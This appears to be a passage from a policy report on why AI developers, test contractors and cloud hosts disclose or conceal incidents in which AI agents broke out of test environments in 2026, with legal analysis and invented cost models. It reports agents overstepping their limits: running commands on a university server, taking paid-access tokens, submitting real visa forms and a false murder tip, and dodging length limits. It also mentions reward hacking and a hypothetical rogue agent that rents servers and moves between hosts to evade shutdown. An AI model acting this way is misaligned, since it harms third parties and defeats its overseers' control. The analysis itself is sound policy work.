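The public would have learned from a post by Google that a fourth large developer was involved, while politicians were trying to work out how common such break-ins were. Google could fairly argue that the post would have taught other developers little, because the open connection had been public knowledge since 30 July.

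### Why Google took longer

Differences in severity are the best innocent explanation for the different disclosure dates. Google's incidents seem to have been the mildest, and Anthropic's, which included stolen data and malicious software on strangers' machines, were probably the worst. The older cyber-attack data pointed weakly to the opposite order. But OpenAI disclosed an incident involving a single website within six days, while Google said nothing about incidents involving three companies. Most of the evidence that Google's incidents were mild also comes from Google.

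The time needed to investigate explains very little of the difference between the disclosure dates. Anthropic published before it had made contact with the third victim, OpenAI published while Irregular's audit was still going on, and Meta spoke publicly when its investigation had barely begun. Google said it didn't announce the break-ins because it saw no need to.

The disclosure dates match the companies' stock-market status, but they can't show whether it was the reason for the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI were private and published before any journalist had exposed their incidents. Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are listed, and both spoke only after the press had the story. A listed company may worry more that a careless statement will move its share price or lead to a lawsuit. But Meta and Google also earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend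 on selling AI and may care more about a reputation for candour. The match could also be chance. Four companies make six possible pairs, so if two of them were going to wait for a journalist, there was a one in six chance that they would be the two listed ones even if listing made no difference.

Disclosure policy might matter too. The process Google describes resembles the usual handling of a software flaw, in which whoever finds it tells the system's owner privately. On 4 August, OpenAI promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside tests, which suggests that it had no firm rule in July. If the other developers were also improvising, the differences may depend on who happened to handle each incident.

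The order in which the companies disclosed their incidents probably changed what each stood to lose. Anthropic was the first of Irregular's clients to disclose and could contrast its case with the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw to escape. Meta could describe its incident as similar to those already disclosed, but this gave it little protection. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning its safeguards, its containment and its decision to test models with reduced protections. Google could see how Meta's disclosure had been received and may have preferred to wait.

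When Google disclosed the issue, its lateness became part of the story. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) treats the affair as a failure to manage a supplier, a fairly mild charge against the developers, but she still points out in her headline that Google "went last". If Google had disclosed the issue in early August, few people would have paid much attention to a fourth case of the same fault.

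Four cases can't settle which explanation is right or show how often developers hide incidents. Meta had known about its incident for at most nine days when the news site The Information broke the story. It might otherwise have disclosed the incident the following week, or never. Irregular's August post didn't include the total number of incidents, so the table may be missing another client that kept quiet. All four decisions came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when reporters were asking every developer about rogue agents. The same companies might have behaved differently a year earlier.

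### When several parties know

A developer that uses an outside contractor can't keep an incident entirely to itself, which raises p, the chance that a withheld incident comes out. Suppose four others know, say the contractor, two victims and a rival developer, and each has a 20% chance of revealing the matter. If they act independently, the chance that all four keep quiet is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so

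p = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If only one such party knows, disclosing harms the developer less than silence only when K, the extra harm from being caught staying silent, is more than four times S, the harm from disclosing. If four know, K only has to be more than about 0.7 times S.

The real figure is probably lower, partly because the parties don't act independently. They may all be waiting for the same signal, such as a statement from the developer. In the extreme case, where either all four speak or none does, p is still only 20%.

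Some of them also have much less than a 20% chance of speaking. A confidentiality contract can bring a contractor's chance close to zero. METR (2026) states that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Irregular may work under similar terms. A victim may not want customers to hear that an AI model guessed its password. A victim that never noticed the break-in knows only what others tell it. With a 2% chance for the contractor, 5% for each victim and 20% for the rival, p falls to about 29%.

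Irregular had strong commercial reasons to stay silent even without a contract requiring it. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) puts the company's value at $450 million in 2025, but Irregular's own funding announcement gave its annual revenue only as "millions". A company of that size with a handful of large clients would be badly hurt by losing one, and a tester known for exposing its clients would soon lose business. Irregular was also at least partly at fault, so each further case that became public damaged its own reputation.

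Irregular behaved much as these incentives would predict. It warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, which was good for its clients. But when a reporter asked in early August whether other clients were affected, it declined to say, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. By its own later account, it had already told Google. Its August post then said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment, so either Irregular didn't count Google as relevant or the statement was wrong. Whatever the intention, readers would have concluded that there was no fourth developer to look for, which made exposure less likely.

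Contracts restrain companies better than individuals. Unnamed people revealed Meta's incident within nine days of Irregular's warning, even though the organisations involved had said nothing. A developer that relies on its contractor's silence therefore also relies on everyone who works there to stay silent.

Developers and contractors could settle the question before a test begins. Irregular now recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. If Irregular's contracts had also let it disclose an incident 30 days after warning the client, Google could have kept the Gemini break-ins quiet only until the end of August.

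## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and the legal cost of candour

After its July review found three break-ins, Anthropic kept searching its old test records and in September disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target, tried eight times to leave the exercise, and then attacked a stranger's machine that it took for part of the test. On 9 October Anthropic published a batch of milder cases.

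The October cases are useful for judging how much candour hurts a company. The incidents did hardly any damage, so most of the trouble that followed came from disclosing them.

### What the wider search found

Anthropic began with tests in which its Claude models should have been offline, then moved on to tests and internal work in which they had internet access on purpose. In a passage that PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes, the company writes that it first looked for incidents as severe as the summer's, found none, and then broadened the search to less severe ones. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them:

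- Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script that would return any file on the server, used it to copy the script's own code, spotted a flaw there, and ran commands on the server to finish its calculation.
- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Another model, Haiku 4.5, had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
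- Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to get data that normally costs money.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on Anthropic's own web tools, which is there partly to block attacks.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. That gap could be awkward in a lawsuit, because Anthropic had evidently thought about what a model might do on strangers' websites but left out form submissions.

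The State Department itself, rather than Anthropic, revealed that it had received the 20 visa applications. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. If Anthropic found them in late September 2026, as a White House statement implies, most of them took about 13 months to detect, far longer than in the Philadelphia or Medicare cases. The applications were incomplete and nobody processed them, so consular staff had little reason to look closely.

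Anthropic was much quicker to notify people about the incidents than to detect them. It found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A Japanese account, @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, says Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. Anthropic also notified the State Department on 8 October.

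### Police, White House and press

The police called the delay "unacceptable", although a spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it. In the statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, they also objected that an AI system had made up a tip and presented it as coming from someone who knew about the murder.

The White House went further through the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit whose members include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic had briefed the force, which told all AI companies on the day Anthropic published its post to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the force also warned that it would not tolerate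 late reports, but did not specify any penalties. The guidance from NIST, CISA and the NSA the following week was voluntary. The force's statement probably did not create a duty a court would enforce.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the force's description of the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The word "fraudulent" would worry a company's lawyers because fraud normally requires deliberate deception. Anthropic had written that Claude seemed to be producing example content when it sent the tip, without trying to mislead anyone. Officials used a word with a criminal meaning for mostly harmless acts on the day the company voluntarily disclosed them.

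Press coverage didn't match the severity of the incidents either. Of the October cases, running commands on the university's server was the closest to hacking, but headlines focused on the cases involving the police and visas. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* opened by asking whether Claude was a snitch. The same article reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the incidents by advising companies to assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. A company could therefore badly misjudge S, the cost of disclosing, if it bases its estimate on the damage its agent did.

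### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not involved. On that view, a company that discloses an incident harms its rivals as well as itself.

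CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also told investors its models might gain access to third-party systems and that it could face lawsuits over harm they cause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft in which the company conceded that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to judge their safety.

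Reporters found these warnings extraordinary, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, so the number of pages is weak evidence of candour. The reference to real incidents is better evidence. It is also legally prudent, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a materially misleading prospectus without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

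A warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it already has. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. Meanwhile, Google's parent, Alphabet, had told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued, and the Ninth Circuit allowed their main claims to go ahead in 2021. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million. That payment is part of K, the extra harm from having kept quiet, because the investors sued over the silence rather than the flaw.

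A coming share sale therefore gives a company reasons both to withhold bad news and to disclose it. Disclosure may lower the share price, but buyers may sue if an incident comes out after the sale. Anthropic had a good reason to publish its October cases before it filed, although the search that found them had started in July and the timing may have been unrelated to the listing.

### How a candid report becomes evidence

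A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The last requirement can defeat a claim by itself, because many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a company that spent money investigating a break-in may have suffered no injury or property damage.

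Much of the argument in such a case would be about foreseeability, meaning whether a careful company would have expected this kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that courts and textbooks still use. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

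Suppose, with invented figures, that checking every test network by hand costs $50,000 and an escape would do $2 million of damage. If a developer reasonably puts the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected loss is $20,000, so it can skip the check without being negligent. If it then discovers that an agent has escaped and raises its estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $200,000 and skipping the check becomes negligent.

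What a company learns from one incident mostly increases its liability for the next. Staying silent doesn't remove that liability, because the company's knowledge counts whether or not it has told anyone. Publishing, however, increases rivals' liability too. After 30 July, when Anthropic described the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, no other developer could easily claim that such a fault was unforeseeable.

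The wording of a report matters too, since a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. Anthropic has published some that a plaintiff could quote. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described what the company had changed since the break-ins. According to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company conceded that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. It also disclosed that it had seen signs in February of a model finding loopholes to earn rewards in training, and that a review begun in April had found faults in more than 10% of its training environments. A plaintiff could use both dates to argue that Anthropic had warning before the summer.

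In September Anthropic described its models' behaviour as "recklessness". The word would probably help a plaintiff less than it seems to, because a court would consider the company's state of mind, not the model's. But reckless conduct by a company can justify punitive damages in many states, so a cautious lawyer would have chosen another word.

### Internal records and privilege

Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. A developer might have to hand over ag transcripts, monitoring alerts and staff messages, and it must preserve these records once it expects a lawsuit. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes "Who knew, and when?" as the question most likely to matter after an incident, and those records usually contain the answer.

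Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so if an engineer saw an alert on 27 June, the company can't hide the date by mentioning it in an email to a lawyer. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but not those it would have produced anyway.

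The bank Capital One learned how narrow that protection can be after a data breach in 2019. Its lawyers commissioned a report from Mandiant, a security firm that already worked for the bank. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, largely because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

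An AI developer that wants others to learn from an incident faces the same difficulty, because it is hard to share information widely and still keep it confidential. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins independently. The evidence METR receives may be more valuable to the public than anything Anthropic's lawyers keep confidential, but sharing it will make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that it is privileged.

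### The intent problem in US hacking law

Negligence matters so much because the obvious statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits these cases badly. It applies, among other things, to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Fischer and Presta's doubt about proving intent is strongest for a case like the university server, where nobody had asked the model to break into anything. It is weaker for a hacking test, where the developer does want its model to attack a computer, though not the one it actually attacked.

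Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But Congress excluded claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't easily use the Act to sue a developer for building an agent carelessly.

Repeated incidents may weaken the defence. Irregular put the rate of escapes in its advanced simulations below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July would have produced about 14 escapes. A developer that knew the rate and kept running simulations without a fix could hardly claim that an escape was unexpected, which would help to prove negligence and perhaps recklessness. It is much less clear that the developer would have *intended* to enter any particular stranger's computer.

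Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate when the victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offence is plausible. His claim is too strong for the US, where prosecutors choose which cases to bring, but it is closer to the rule in countries such as Germany.

### Does liability discourage record-keeping?

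A company has a reason to keep fewer internal records if those records could help it lose a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports a similar effect after ordinary cyber-attacks, based on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. Lawyers often direct the response to a breach, and some of them tell investigators not to write a report, recommend improvements or share findings widely inside the company, because doing so could weaken privilege. As a result, the company learns less from the breach.

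An AI developer could easily copy these habits, and then nobody would write the two-page explanation of how the agent got out. That explanation would be the document most useful to rival developers, and also the one a plaintiff's lawyer would most want.

Records can also help a defendant. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could state in July that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment. A jury may assume the worst about a company that has a policy of writing nothing down.

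Supporters of liability also argue more broadly that a company will try harder to prevent harm by its agents if it has to pay for that harm. They are right, but liability prevents fewer incidents when companies expect to get away with hiding them. In the first row of the table in the report's opening section, disclosing an incident costs 10 units and hiding it costs 6 on average. A precaution that cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 10% therefore saves 1 unit for a company that would disclose the incident, but only 0.6 for a company that would hide it.

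Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, an internal memo admitting that the team should have checked the network would add little to the victim's case, and engineers could write more freely about why an incident happened. But the victim would still have to prove that the developer's agent did the damage, so the company would still have a reason to hide the incident. Records of good precautions would also be less useful as a defence.

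### Weil's and Hawley's proposals

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for advanced AI. He argues that courts should treat training and deploying it as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting with explosives. He also wants punitive damages that don't require malice, and laws requiring developers to carry insurance.

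No developer could pay for a true catastrophe, so the threat of being sued afterwards doesn't deter developers enough. Weil would therefore make them pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

Suppose that a way of running agents has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million. If the same practice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a small incident, the extra damages in each small incident would have to be

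$1 million ÷ 0.001 = $1 billion.

This would give developers equally strong reasons to prevent small incidents and to hide any they failed to prevent. With a 30% chance of exposure, the additional penalty for silence, K, would have to be more than 2.3 times S, or over $2.3 billion, before disclosure became cheaper. The incidents Weil would use as warnings are the ones other developers most need to hear about. His scheme would work much better with a large discount for companies that report first, or with outside inspection that made incidents difficult to hide.

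Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, favours product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. The grounds for suing would include careless design, inadequate warnings and defects that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A claim over such a defect wouldn't require proof of carelessness.

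The bill gives developers one reason to be candid, because a developer that has warned its customers of a danger is in a stronger position if one of them sues. It is better suited to cases where a chatbot harms its user than to cases where an agent escapes from a test. Someone harmed by an escaped agent was never a customer and had no chance to read a warning. The model may also never have been on sale, in which case a court would first have to decide whether it counts as a product.

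### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Officials have responded to the incidents of 2026 mainly by asking questions. The table leaves out the Australian inquiries and Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta.

| Inquiry | Company | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Official confirmed it on 30 September |
| Senator Hawley | OpenAI | Opened in September |
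| Representative Casar | Anthropic | Follow-up letter sent after a first reply on 24 August |
| Super Intelligence Force | Anthropic | Demanded full transparency on 9 October |
| EU AI Office | OpenAI | Investigation opened |

The FTC's investigation looks like the most serious of the American ones, but it's poor evidence that candour backfires. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an official had confirmed the investigation. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures can't have started it, though they may have widened it.

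Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had written to Anthropic on 10 August about the break-ins it disclosed in July. His second letter, which his office published, called the company's answers "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted. It also had not told him how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, or whether it had disclosed those events to anyone. One disclosure had led to a demand for all the others, and a company that expects this may prefer not to make the first one.

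Yet Casar complained about what Anthropic had left out. The EU AI Office acted because it found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, and the Philadelphia police and Australia's prime minister both objected to delay. Much of the official anger in 2026 was about late or incomplete disclosure, and a company can avoid that anger by disclosing sooner and more fully.

The number of private lawsuits filed by the end of 2026 would show little about the legal consequences of disclosure, because a victim has two years from the act or the discovery of the damage to bring a civil claim under the federal hacking statute. Some victims may never sue, because a lawsuit would make their names public. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic withheld the names of outside organisations in October partly because some had asked it to.

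Hospitals also once feared that admitting mistakes would bring lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits there fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, and a company whose server a stranger's AI has entered has little in common with a patient who knows their doctor. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that admitting a mistake always leads to a lawsuit. The Michigan programme combined disclosure with compensation, which developers could also offer without asking for silence in return.

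### Have customers left?

OpenAI's reported revenue shows no obvious loss of customers. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That would be a rise of up to 75% in under seven weeks, soon after the worst publicity in the company's history. However, the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and OpenAI did not confirm the second.

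Even if both are accurate, they can't show what OpenAI would have earned without the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and the business it brought in may have hidden the loss of some cautious customers. A bank that decided against a contract wouldn't show up in the total.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considers slow by Anthropic's standards. He blames weaker models, competition from Astra and customers' concerns about how one product retains their data, and doesn't mention the break-ins. If customers had been punishing companies for rogue agents, OpenAI should have suffered more than Anthropic, but it seems to have done better.

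Customers may also have had no safer developer to switch to. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. If only one developer had disclosed such an incident, it might have lost far more business.

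## Compute providers: what a host gains by staying silent

Developers, testers and victims have made most of the public statements about the rogue agents of 2026. Compute providers have said much less, although an agent outside its developer's control still needs a machine to run on, and the machine's owner has records that nobody else does. Cloud companies have faced a similar choice about what to admit when hackers broke into their own systems. In two cases, Microsoft's in 2023 and Oracle's in 2025, the company's public statements can be compared with what it knew or told others.

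### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers read Microsoft-hosted email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The State Department spotted the intrusion on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day.

On 11 July, 25 days later, Microsoft publicly blamed Storm-0558, a group operating from China. On 6 September, it published its explanation of how the group got the key, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The company wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the saved copy of its memory (a crash dump) had wrongly included the key. Staff had moved the crash dump to a less protected network, where the hackers had probably taken it through an engineer's account. Microsoft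 said that its investigation "has concluded" and that it had corrected the faults.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of federal officials and private experts who investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft admitted the error to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the post. It told the Board that the errors were "not material", and later that describing its deliberations about an update would reveal privileged legal advice. It added a correction on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing the post and after repeated questions from the Board.

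Microsoft had disclosed the break-in, but customers didn't know that the company had no idea how the hackers had got the key, and so it couldn't be sure it had closed the gap. In its March correction, Microsoft wrote that it had found no crash dump with the key in it, but still didn't explain how the hackers had got it. It could have written the same thing in November. This weakens the best defence of the delay, which is that the investigation was still running and an early correction might have needed correcting again.

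The Board also found that Microsoft had put off contacting CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, until it was more certain of the facts. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

Customers' ability to check Microsoft's account of the hack depended on what they had paid for. The State Department detected the hackers with a log that Microsoft included only in a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so it couldn't see what the hackers had done before Microsoft switched on the extra logging. A cloud company that charges extra for such logs can therefore lower p, the chance that somebody else reveals an incident, without hiding anything. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide these logs free and keep them for at least six months.

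### Oracle's denial

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. On 20 March, a hacker offered to sell about six million records that he said came from Oracle's cloud and concerned more than 140,000 customers. Oracle gave different audiences different accounts of what had happened.

| Date in 2025 | Audience | What Oracle said |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | The press | Nobody had breached Oracle Cloud, and no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data |
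| By 2 April | Some customers, in private | A hacker had broken into a computer system and stolen old login details |
| From 7 April | Customers, in writing | A hacker had taken user names from two "obsolete" servers that were never part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure |

Gatlan's *Oracle denies breach after hacker claims theft of 6 million data records* (2025) reports the denial. Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen* describes the private notices, relaying a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. The written notice is better documented. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* quotes a copy that a security expert obtained, and Oracle itself forwarded the email to CSO, which published *Oracle admits breach of ‘obsolete servers,’ denies main cloud platform affected*.

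The three statements are consistent only if "Oracle Cloud" refers to a single product. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, believes the hacker broke into servers for an older service called Oracle Classic. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* accepts that the denial was technically true on this reading. A customer of the older service who read the March denial would still have concluded there was nothing to worry about.

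In its later notice, Oracle told clients that nobody had used the old system since 2017, yet the leaked data included records from late 2024 and 2025. Journalists at the German technology site heise examined samples from the hacker. The samples contained email addresses, usernames and scrambled passwords, and some of the data had dates as late as March 2025. According to heise's *Oracle intrusion*, Oracle didn't answer the journalists' questions.

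How long Oracle took to notify its customers depends on when it learned of the theft. National Law Review dates the discovery to late February. If that is right, Oracle withheld the news for about six weeks before sending written notices, and its March denial was an attempt to mislead. If Oracle first heard of the theft from the hacker's advertisement, it sent the notices 18 days later and was not withholding what it knew, but its denial was still a guess that it presented as fact within a day.

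No federal body publicly settled the matter. On 16 April, nine days after the written notices began, CISA (2025) warned organisations that stolen logins might work on their other systems. The agency cited "public reporting" as its source for the possible breach and said the scope was unconfirmed.

Oracle's customers may have minded the lack of publicity less than outsiders did, because a host's business customers have their own reputations to protect. After a separate attack on Oracle later in 2025, employees of Oracle customers sued. One of their complaints alleged that Oracle and some of those employers "have chosen a strategy of silence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025). No court had ruled on the allegation.

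### What a host knows about its tenants

Both companies were victims of those break-ins and had angry customers who wanted answers. A host whose tenant is a rogue agent may have neither problem, because the agent pays its bills and the people it harms have no dealings with the host.

A host sees a tenant's payment details and network connections but little else, because it generally promises not to read customers' data and tenants can encrypt what they store. To the host, an agent probing thousands of websites looks like a security company, and an agent running copies of an AI model looks like a start-up.

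A victim who finds the attacker's IP address in its logs can look up which host owns it and complain. But the address doesn't identify the tenant, who may be another victim whose machine the agent has taken over. Most such complaints concern ordinary spam and hacking, so the host's abuse team has little reason to suspect AI.

A host's records can be very useful to investigators once somebody asks for them. On 21 June 2023, five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft, investigators obtained a complete disk copy of a server that the hacking group Storm-0558 had rented from an American company. The company released the copy after the government served legal papers. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the copy held valuable evidence about the hackers' methods.

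Hosts have a legitimate reason to wait for legal papers. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what they may voluntarily disclose about customers, especially the contents of files and anything they give to the government. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for protecting the host's own property. Hosts have more freedom to tell a private victim which server attacked it and when, so the Act doesn't justify complete silence. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody controls is a "customer" whose privacy the Act protects.

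The law doesn't push hosts towards reporting either. The state laws on critical safety incidents bind AI developers, not companies that only rent out machines. The Board recommended that cloud companies report suspected attacks by foreign states even where no rule requires it, but it meant attacks on the companies' own systems. An agent that rents a server with a valid payment method hasn't attacked the host.

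### Ignore it, close the account or report it

A developer that discovers a rogue agent chooses mainly between disclosing the incident and keeping quiet. A host can also close the account for breaking the terms of service and tell nobody. Abuse teams close accounts all the time, so the host can do this without consulting lawyers or deciding to conceal anything.

Suppose a rogue agent has earned money online and uses it to rent processors under a false name. For a sense of scale, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service in one day in May 2026, while doing a job its operator had given it. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894. If the rogue agent spends $6,500 a day, of which the host keeps $2,000 as profit, and would stay another 60 days, the host would make $120,000 by doing nothing.

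Suppose an engineer at a host discovers that a tenant is an AI agent that has been attacking other companies. Reporting it would cost the host S = $1 million in lawyers' fees, staff time and unwelcome scrutiny. If the host quietly closes the account and this later comes out, it loses an additional K = $4 million. K rises to $9 million if the host knowingly kept taking the agent's money. These figures and the chances of exposure in the table are invented.

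| Course | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Rent kept | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the agent | 30% | $10 million | $120,000 | $2.88 million |
| Close the account quietly | 5% | $5 million | None | $250,000 |
| Report it | Not applicable | $1 million for certain | None | $1 million |

A host is more likely to be exposed if it ignores the agent, because the attacks continue and more victims trace them to its servers. Closing the account stops the attacks from those servers. But hosts routinely delete former customers' disks and logs, so the best evidence may also disappear within weeks of the closure without anyone having decided to destroy it.

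Lost rent gives a large host little reason to stay silent. It would give up $120,000 to be rid of the agent, and it loses the same amount whether it closes the account quietly or reports it. The temptation to keep a paying tenant is stronger for a small host that is short of money, or when the tenant is a developer that spends billions.

Penalties for harbouring a rogue agent would therefore make ignoring it more expensive, but they may not have the intended effect, because quiet closure would remain the cheapest course. For reporting to be cheaper at a 5% chance of exposure, K for quiet closure would have to rise from $4 million to more than $19 million. Alternatively, S could fall to $200,000, for instance if the host could report in confidence to a body that already knew how to handle such cases. A rule that hosts must keep the disks of accounts they close for suspected AI misuse would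 also help, by raising p, the chance of exposure. At 25%, quiet closure would cost $1.25 million, more than reporting.

### Where the agent goes next

If the only copy of the agent was on the host's server, closing the account and deleting the agent solves the problem, and a report would mostly serve to teach others. But the host usually can't tell whether there is another copy. An agent with money and a copy elsewhere can open an account with a competitor the same day.

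Suppose each host needs 30 days to notice the agent, and the agent needs two days to set itself up again elsewhere. The agent is then running for 30 days out of every 32, or 94% of the time, even though every host behaves responsibly by its own standards. If the first host passes on the payment details and a description of the traffic, and this helps the next host notice within three days, the agent is running for three days out of five, or 60% of the time. That is still bad, but the agent now has to pay to set up again every few days and leaves new evidence each time. The warning would help less if the agent changed its payment details and habits.

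When a host closes an account without reporting the agent, the model's developer also doesn't learn about the incident. If the agent was running on a stolen copy of the model, the host may have the only evidence of the theft. Whatever the agent left on victims' machines stays there, because nobody has told them to look for it.

Delaying a public announcement can be reasonable. Police may want the agent left running for a few days to see who or what it contacts, and an early announcement would spoil that. But the host would then need to tell the police before closing the account, and a host that stays silent doesn't do this.

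Warning victims takes effort as well. In the Microsoft case, some people took the company's notices for spam and ignored them, and the FBI eventually contacted every account holder it had identified. A host that sends one automated email to a victim's general address has technically given notice but may not have warned anybody.

### Modal and the customer's mistake

One reason for hosts to speak up is that they can often blame the customer. The clearest example from 2026 is Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing for AI. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a test environment that a Modal customer had left open to the internet, and used it to launch the attack.

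Hugging Face described the episode on 27 or 28 July (press accounts differ) and wrote only that the environment was on another provider's infrastructure. OpenAI didn't name the provider, Modal, either, according to Fortune (2026). Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) identified Modal in a Reuters report, and its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the story to them. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes a similar statement he gave to the press on 28 July. He said that a customer had published an access point that let anyone run code in its sandboxes, and that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way."

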